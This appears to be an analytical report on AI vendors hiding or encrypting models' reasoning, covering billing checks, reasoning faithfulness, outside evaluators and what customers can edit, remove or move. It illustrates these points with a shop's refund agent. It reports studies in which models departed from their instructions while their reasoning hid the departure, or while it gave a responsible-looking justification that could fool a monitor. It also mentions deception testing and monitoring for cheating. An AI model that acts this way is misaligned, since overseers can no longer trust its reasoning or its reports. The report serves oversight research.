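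Panfilov and colleagues accidentally checked real bills when they compared the length of the reasoning they recovered with the number of tokens the vendors reported, on 120 programming problems for each model. At all three vendors, the median ratio was 1.00, and between 82% and 89% of the recovered texts were within 5% of the reported length. If a vendor had been adding many tokens that the model never produced, the recovered texts should have been much shorter than the reported length.

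The comparison is good evidence against gross overcharging in July, but it wasn't a proper audit, because the team assumed that the reported counts were right, sometimes used them to choose between imperfect readings of a block, and measured the recovered text with the vendors' own counters. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison now that the vendors have fixed the flaw.

None of these checks would catch a model that honestly reasons for longer than it needs to, a case Hoque and colleagues leave out of their study. Such unneeded reasoning may affect the shop's bill more than dishonesty does. The shop can lower the effort setting and see whether the decisions get worse.

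### How much the reasoning would explain

A vendor could reply that customers lose little, because reasoning text is an imperfect account of what drives a model's behavior. The model writes this text on the way to an answer, but the computation that determines the answer may not depend on it. By this argument, hiding r2 does the shop little harm if r2 wouldn't reliably show why the agent paid.

Recent research partly supports this. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing one step at a time from their written reasoning and counting the step as necessary if the answer changed. For most general-purpose models, the steps were largely unnecessary. But for OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, steps were necessary 74 to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, and 24% of the time on the sixth, a set of medical questions. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning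 model, the figure was 54% on school mathematics problems. The reply is therefore much stronger for some models and subjects than for others.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which is closer to the shop's problem, tested whether models stayed faithful to a source document when that was their task. When GPT-4o departed from the source, its reasoning most often didn't mention the departure. This is the vendors' best argument for restricting access to the reasoning, since reading it wouldn't have helped in those cases.

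A Claude Sonnet model, by contrast, argued in 65% of its responses to the sources that caused trouble that the source was misinformation, and then departed from it. According to the study, this is especially dangerous because the reasoning looks responsible to a monitor who doesn't know the original instruction. The shop wrote the instruction, so if it could read reasoning in which its agent called the 30-day limit unfair and set it aside, it would know exactly what to fix. The Claude result therefore supports letting customers read the reasoning next to the inputs.

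Both studies probably tested reasoning that the models wrote in their visible output. OpenAI doesn't return o4-mini's hidden reasoning, and *Emergent Unfaithfulness* prompted the models to reason step by step. The results may not carry over to r2.

Panfilov and colleagues offer more direct but mixed evidence. When Opus 4.8 began its reasoning with the answer, the steps that followed can't explain how it got there, but anyone who read the full reasoning could see that the answer came first. The hidden reasoning of GPT models was often too compressed to follow easily. In one published session, a model trying to repair an operating system wrote, "Given the marinade gloom, I propose to patch stage2 assembly". A shop would learn little from pages of such text, though some of the strangeness may come from errors in recovering it.

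The reply does show that the shop shouldn't treat reasoning as proof. Even if r2 contained the wrong date, the shop should run the experiment with the date spelled out. But the shop can use an imperfect account to decide what to test first. OpenAI itself monitors its models' reasoning for signs of cheating, and text that is useful for that purpose can also be useful to customers.

If the full reasoning is an unreliable guide to why the model behaved as it did, another model's summary of it is presumably even less reliable. Vendors therefore can't easily argue both that the full reasoning would explain too little and that the summary is an adequate replacement.

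### Who can still read it

A few outside evaluators have far better access than customers do. One is METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and behavior. In the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

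Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic says some safety information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so it would rather have evaluators study it and publish their conclusions than release it to everyone.

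In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. METR may disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. This is an important protection, and customers have no equivalent for summaries of reasoning. The mathematics summaries did not indicate what had been left out.

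OpenAI has also given outside evaluators more access. Its *strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside teams have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing just before release is too late, because a model can already do harm while the company is using it internally. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, hoped to become an embedded evaluator. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR and two other organizations. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic's arrangement seems to give broader access than OpenAI's, but to only one team.

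Other researchers get the same summaries and encrypted blocks as any customer. They can study open-weight models instead, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) does this to compare models' reasoning with their answers. But findings from those models may not apply to Claude or GPT. Even the leading vendors' models differ. Panfilov and colleagues found compressed reasoning more often in GPT models than in Claude or Gemini, which nobody could have learned from the summaries. They write that, for a short time, other researchers could check old theories about hidden reasoning against real examples.

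One proposal is for vendors to eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, so that many more people could look for misbehavior. Vendors would probably resist this for any model still useful to distillers, such as Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic has since released better ones. The proposal is more realistic for models several generations old, but fewer customers depend on those.

Embedded evaluators also can't do much for the shop. METR may discover that a model tends to deceive people, but it won't investigate a $60 refund. For cases like that, a vendor could let a verified customer request the full reasoning behind a few disputed decisions each month. A distiller needs many thousands of examples, so a small quota would be of little use to one, as long as the vendor could stop people from using fake accounts to get more.

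## What customers can still correct, remove and take elsewhere

Finding the cause of a wrong refund helps the shop only if the shop can then change something. Control over an agent already in use consists of five powers: correcting a mistake in its context, removing something from the context, going back to an earlier point to try again, replacing the agent's instructions, and moving the work to another model or vendor.

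The developer can use these powers directly, by changing the transcript or the program. The end user has them only if the developer provides a button or grants a request. Vendors' limits therefore restrict the developer first, and they can help or hurt the end user.

The table shows how each power applies to the refund agent after its third reply, when the transcript is S, T, u1, r1, a1, u2, r2, a2, u3, r3, a3. Two columns cover the two settings of Anthropic's prefix check, which tests whether anything before a thinking block has changed. The last column covers an open-weight model that the shop runs on its own machines.

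| What the shop wants to do | Check with errors | Check with blocks dropped | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the return period in a1 | The request fails until the shop deletes r2 and r3 | The agent answers without r2 and r3 | The shop keeps r2 and r3, or corrects them too |
| Remove a card number from u1 | The request fails until the shop deletes r1, r2 and r3 | The agent answers without them, but they stay in the shop's copy | The shop cuts the number out of both text and reasoning |
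| Return to the end of the first turn and try a different u2 | Works, with r1 | Works, with r1 | Works, with r1 |
| Replace S | The request fails until the shop deletes all the reasoning | The agent answers without its earlier reasoning | Works, but the old reasoning may assume the old policy |
| Move to another vendor's model | Text and tool calls move | Text and tool calls move | Text, tool calls and readable reasoning move |

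The shop can edit the readable text in every column. The prefix check blocks one combination, edited text followed by reasoning from before the edit.

### Edits that keep the later reasoning

Some customers can still get that combination with older models or accounts, but developers who want the most capable model from Anthropic or OpenAI have to give it up.

Losing the later reasoning does little harm if it relied on the mistake, because the shop should want it gone. But if the shop only fixed a spelling mistake in a1, r2 is still as good as it was, and losing it is a waste. So the rule is hardest to justify for the least important edits, which developers can usually skip.

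The editing limit does more damage when one block mixes good and bad reasoning. Suppose that in r2 the agent used the wrong return period but also worked out from a photo which part of the kettle had failed. With Claude, the shop can only keep or delete the whole block. With an open-weight model, the shop could read r2, change the return period and keep the finding about the part. It would then have to test whether the model works well with altered reasoning, since training may not have prepared the model for that.

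Before making the edit, the shop can partly remedy this by asking the agent to list what it has established about the order and what it still needs to check. The agent still has all its reasoning when it answers. The shop then fixes any errors in the list, corrects a1 and deletes the reasoning that the correction invalidates. The list survives because it is part of a normal reply.

Such a list will leave things out, but Anthropic's advice on compaction suggests that a good one can keep most of what the agent needs.

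### Trying again and changing the instructions

The shop can still branch conversations under the prefix check, but it has more trouble replaying old ones with only one thing changed. For example, the shop may want to know whether a stricter version of S would have prevented last month's wrong refunds. It can take each conversation up to the point of the refund, replace S and let the agent decide again. But replacing S invalidates all the earlier reasoning, so the agent decides without it. If the agent now refuses the refund, either the stricter policy or the missing reasoning could be responsible.

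The shop can separate the effect of the new policy from that of the missing reasoning by also running the old S without the earlier reasoning. If the agent then refuses 4 of 50 refunds under the old policy and 30 of 50 under the new one, the policy change probably caused the difference. Strictly, this result applies only to an agent without its earlier reasoning. With an open-weight model, the shop could keep the reasoning in both versions, but reasoning written under the old policy might then weaken the effect of the new one.

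For live conversations, replacing the instructions is less of a problem than it appears from the table. A refund conversation rarely lasts more than a day, and a new conversation has no reasoning to lose, so the shop can use the new S for new customers. If a change can't wait, as with a fraud warning, the shop can append a system message and keep all the reasoning.

### A card number in the first message

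Removal tests the customer's control most, because the shop can't leave the old text in place and add a correction. Suppose the customer writes in u1 that the kettle arrived broken, asks for a refund to her card, and includes the full card number. The shop's program finds the number only after the agent's third reply.

To follow Anthropic's advice on removing secrets, the shop takes these steps:

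1. Search the whole transcript for the number, including tool calls and tool results, because the agent may have repeated it.
2. Replace it everywhere with a phrase such as "card number removed".
3. Find where it first appeared, which here is u1.
4. Delete every thinking block after that point, so r1, r2 and r3.

The next request then contains S, T, u1′, a1, u2, a2, u3, a3, u4. Apart from the number, it still includes the customer's messages, the order record and the agent's replies. It includes none of the agent's reasoning, because the number was in the first message. If the customer had first given the number in u3, the shop could have kept r1 and r2.

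The effect on the agent depends on what it had thought but not yet written in a reply. This table's contents are invented because the shop can't read the real ones.

| Deleted block | What it might have contained | Whether the agent can recover it |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | A decision to ask for the order number | Yes, a1 contains the question |
| r2 | A comparison of the delivery date with the 30-day limit | Yes, by comparing them again |
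| r3 | A suspicion, not yet mentioned to the customer, that her photo shows a different kettle | Only if it notices the difference again |

This is a minor drawback for a short refund case. It would be a bigger one for an agent that had worked for six hours after someone pasted a secret into the first message.

The shop can't check whether r2 mentions the card, because the block is encrypted and comes with a summary at most. It probably doesn't, since it deals with dates, but the shop would be relying on that guess if it kept the block. A summary containing the card number would prove that the model had repeated it, but the number could be in the block and missing from the summary. The shop could also ask the agent, but the agent might refuse to discuss its reasoning or get the answer wrong.

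Hidden reasoning can contain private data. In one example from Panfilov and colleagues, it includes a partly blacked-out card number and security code, next to a reminder not to repeat any of it in the reply. A model's reminder to keep a secret out of its answer can therefore copy that secret into its reasoning.

The prefix check helps the customer here, as it does after a planted instruction. If the check is set to return errors, a developer who edits u1 but forgets about the reasoning gets an error on the next request. On an older account using Opus 5.5, the same request succeeds, and the agent may keep working from reasoning that contains the number.

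The setting that drops blocks is less suitable for secrets, because the shop still keeps the blocks in its database and resends them to Anthropic with every request. To remove the number, the shop has to delete the blocks itself.

Even then, the shop has removed the number only from its own copy. The vendor has already received it and may keep earlier requests for a time. If the shop uses message threads, Anthropic also briefly holds the conversation between requests, though it says this copy is encrypted and kept in memory, not on disk.

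The best protection is to catch the card number before the first request. Card numbers have a fixed range of lengths and a final digit that a program can calculate from the others, so a simple filter in the chat window can find most of them. The number then doesn't reach the model, and the shop loses none of the model's reasoning. A filter is much less reliable for information such as a medical diagnosis, which a customer can describe in any words.

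### When limits on developers help end users

The customer with the card number benefits from a rule that restricts the shop. She wants the number removed and has little reason to care about r2. Account binding also helps her if the shop's transcripts leak.

The prefix check doesn't protect the customer from a dishonest shop, which could still rewrite her message (u1) so that she appears to have accepted store credit. The shop would have to drop the later reasoning, but that would suit it, because the agent might have noted there that she wanted her money back. Only a record the shop can't change, such as her own copy of the chat, would help her prove what she wrote.

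The rule can also work against end users by giving developers a reason not to remove information promptly. Suppose someone has worked with an agent all day on a difficult tax return and then asks the developer to delete a remark about an illness from the first message. The developer can do it, but the agent loses the day's reasoning. A developer who worries about worse answers or higher bills has a reason to delay the request or offer to delete the whole conversation instead. The user could make a leftover copy of a password harmless by changing the password, but can't do the same with medical history.

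The limits don't affect most corrections that end users make themselves. When someone edits an earlier message in a chat app, the app usually discards everything after it and generates a new reply. This creates a branch, so the reasoning before the edited message stays valid. An app that let users change an old message and keep the later conversation would fail the check.

People who use Claude Code or the Claude app avoid the technical problem but can't choose how to handle it. Anthropic decides both what the API accepts and which edits the app offers, whereas the shop's customer can at least ask the shop to make an edit.

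### Moving to another vendor

A developer who changes vendors can take the readable conversation but not the model's reasoning. LiteLLM's *v1/messages → /responses Parameter Mapping* describes how the company's software translates requests from Anthropic's format into OpenAI's. The software puts the system prompt in a field called "instructions", restructures the messages as "input", and converts the tool descriptions. The translation loses some details. For example, the software ignores any part of the system prompt that isn't text, and it replaces a precise limit on thinking tokens with a general level of effort.

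The shop cannot translate the thinking blocks for another vendor's model, because only Anthropic can decrypt them. If the shop moved the refund conversation to GPT-6.2, the new model would receive the kettle complaint, the order record and every reply, but it would have to infer the agent's reasons for those replies.

A developer can also use another vendor's model for a single turn. According to Anthropic's documentation, that turn goes at the end of the conversation as text and tool calls, and Claude's earlier reasoning stays valid. The shop could therefore get a second opinion from GPT on a disputed refund and then return to Claude. Claude would receive GPT's answer, but neither model would receive the other's reasoning.

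Reasoning blocks that become unusable when a developer switches between Claude models or accounts can be used again if the developer switches back. Claude's reasoning blocks are useless to a developer who moves permanently to another vendor.

For the refund agent, this dependence is weak. The shop could finish today's conversations with Claude and start tomorrow's with another vendor, and no agent would lose any reasoning. The shop would have to adapt its prompts and test the new model, but it would have to do that without encryption too. A company whose agents work on one program for weeks would have to switch in the middle of that work. It can ask Claude to write a handover note while Claude still has its reasoning, but it will probably lose something.

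Losing the conversation itself would be much worse. Without r2, the shop's agent is slower and may repeat some work, but without a2, the shop can't tell what the agent promised the customer. A shop that keeps its own readable transcript doesn't face this risk, even if it loses the thinking blocks. One that relies on OpenAI's stored responses could lose the text after the default 30 days, and one that keeps only the output of OpenAI's compaction has part of its history in a form that only OpenAI can read.

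Anthropic's message threads are safer in this respect, perhaps by accident. A thread expires after five idle minutes, and the developer's program needs the full conversation to start a new one, so the developer has to keep a copy that would also work elsewhere.

### Open-weight models as an alternative

A developer who runs an open-weight model controls everything in its context, including its reasoning and the opening words of a reply. The UK AI Security Institute lists other benefits. Users can host the model privately, so no data goes back to the company that made it. They can also adapt it to specific tasks, pay only for computing power, and rely on it as a stable base for their products.

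The usual objection to open-weight models is that they are less capable. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated the gap at about three months on 3 December. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The first publicly available closed model to score at least as well, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

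The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. Raschka also notes that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, though customers can't buy those.

The lag also depends on the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that in cybersecurity the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The research group Epoch AI published that estimate on 16 October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available, so the lag may since have shrunk. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photos of furniture assembly. That could matter to a shop whose agent judges photos of broken kettles.

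Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an older analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public data but eight to ten months on private ones. The shop should therefore compare models on its own past cases. Most refund decisions involve a few dates and a short policy, so a model three months or a year behind the best may handle them equally well. A security team trying to find flaws before attackers do has more reason to pay for the newest closed model.

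Cost is a bigger obstacle for a small business. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the model's size as 3 trillion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the parameters alone need 1.5 terabytes of memory, enough to fill eight data-center chips with 192 gigabytes each. If the shop could rent these chips for $4 an hour each, running all eight for a month would cost about $23,000.

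A company that already runs the model can share those chips among many customers. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. If the shop handles 10,000 cases a month and both models use 5,000 reasoning tokens per case, the reasoning would cost $500 a month with Kimi and $1,000 with Opus. On these figures, the shop would need nearly 50 times as many cases for renting its own chips to cost less than buying the output from Moonshot.

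Renting access this way gives up some control, because the host sees the data and can set rules. But unlike with Claude, the shop can read the model's reasoning, which Willison saved to a file when he tried the model through Moonshot's service. It can also move the whole context, including the reasoning, to another company running the same model if the host imposes a rule the shop dislikes.

Smaller open-weight models are a cheaper way to get full control. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that still holds, the shop could run its refund agent on one ordinary computer, using a model as capable as a leading one from late 2025.

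The shop would then have to provide some protections itself, because an open-weight model accepts any reasoning that the developer's program sends. An attacker who could write to the shop's database could insert a false approval into r2. To guard against this, the shop can use a secret key to calculate a code for each block, store the code, and check it before every request, much as vendors do. Unlike a vendor's customers, the shop's staff could also read the block.

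The quality of open-weight models may depend partly on the distillation that vendors are trying to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused people at Moonshot of extracting their models' reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues found that when they began the reasoning of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with a passage of Claude's reasoning, the rest of the reasoning and the answer shifted toward Claude's style. Other models, such as Inkling, showed no comparable effect. This is consistent with Moonshot having trained on Claude's reasoning, though Kimi could also have picked up the style from Claude's text on the public internet. If distillation did help Moonshot, effective restrictions could leave open-weight models further behind, and customers who dislike the restrictions would have a weaker alternative.
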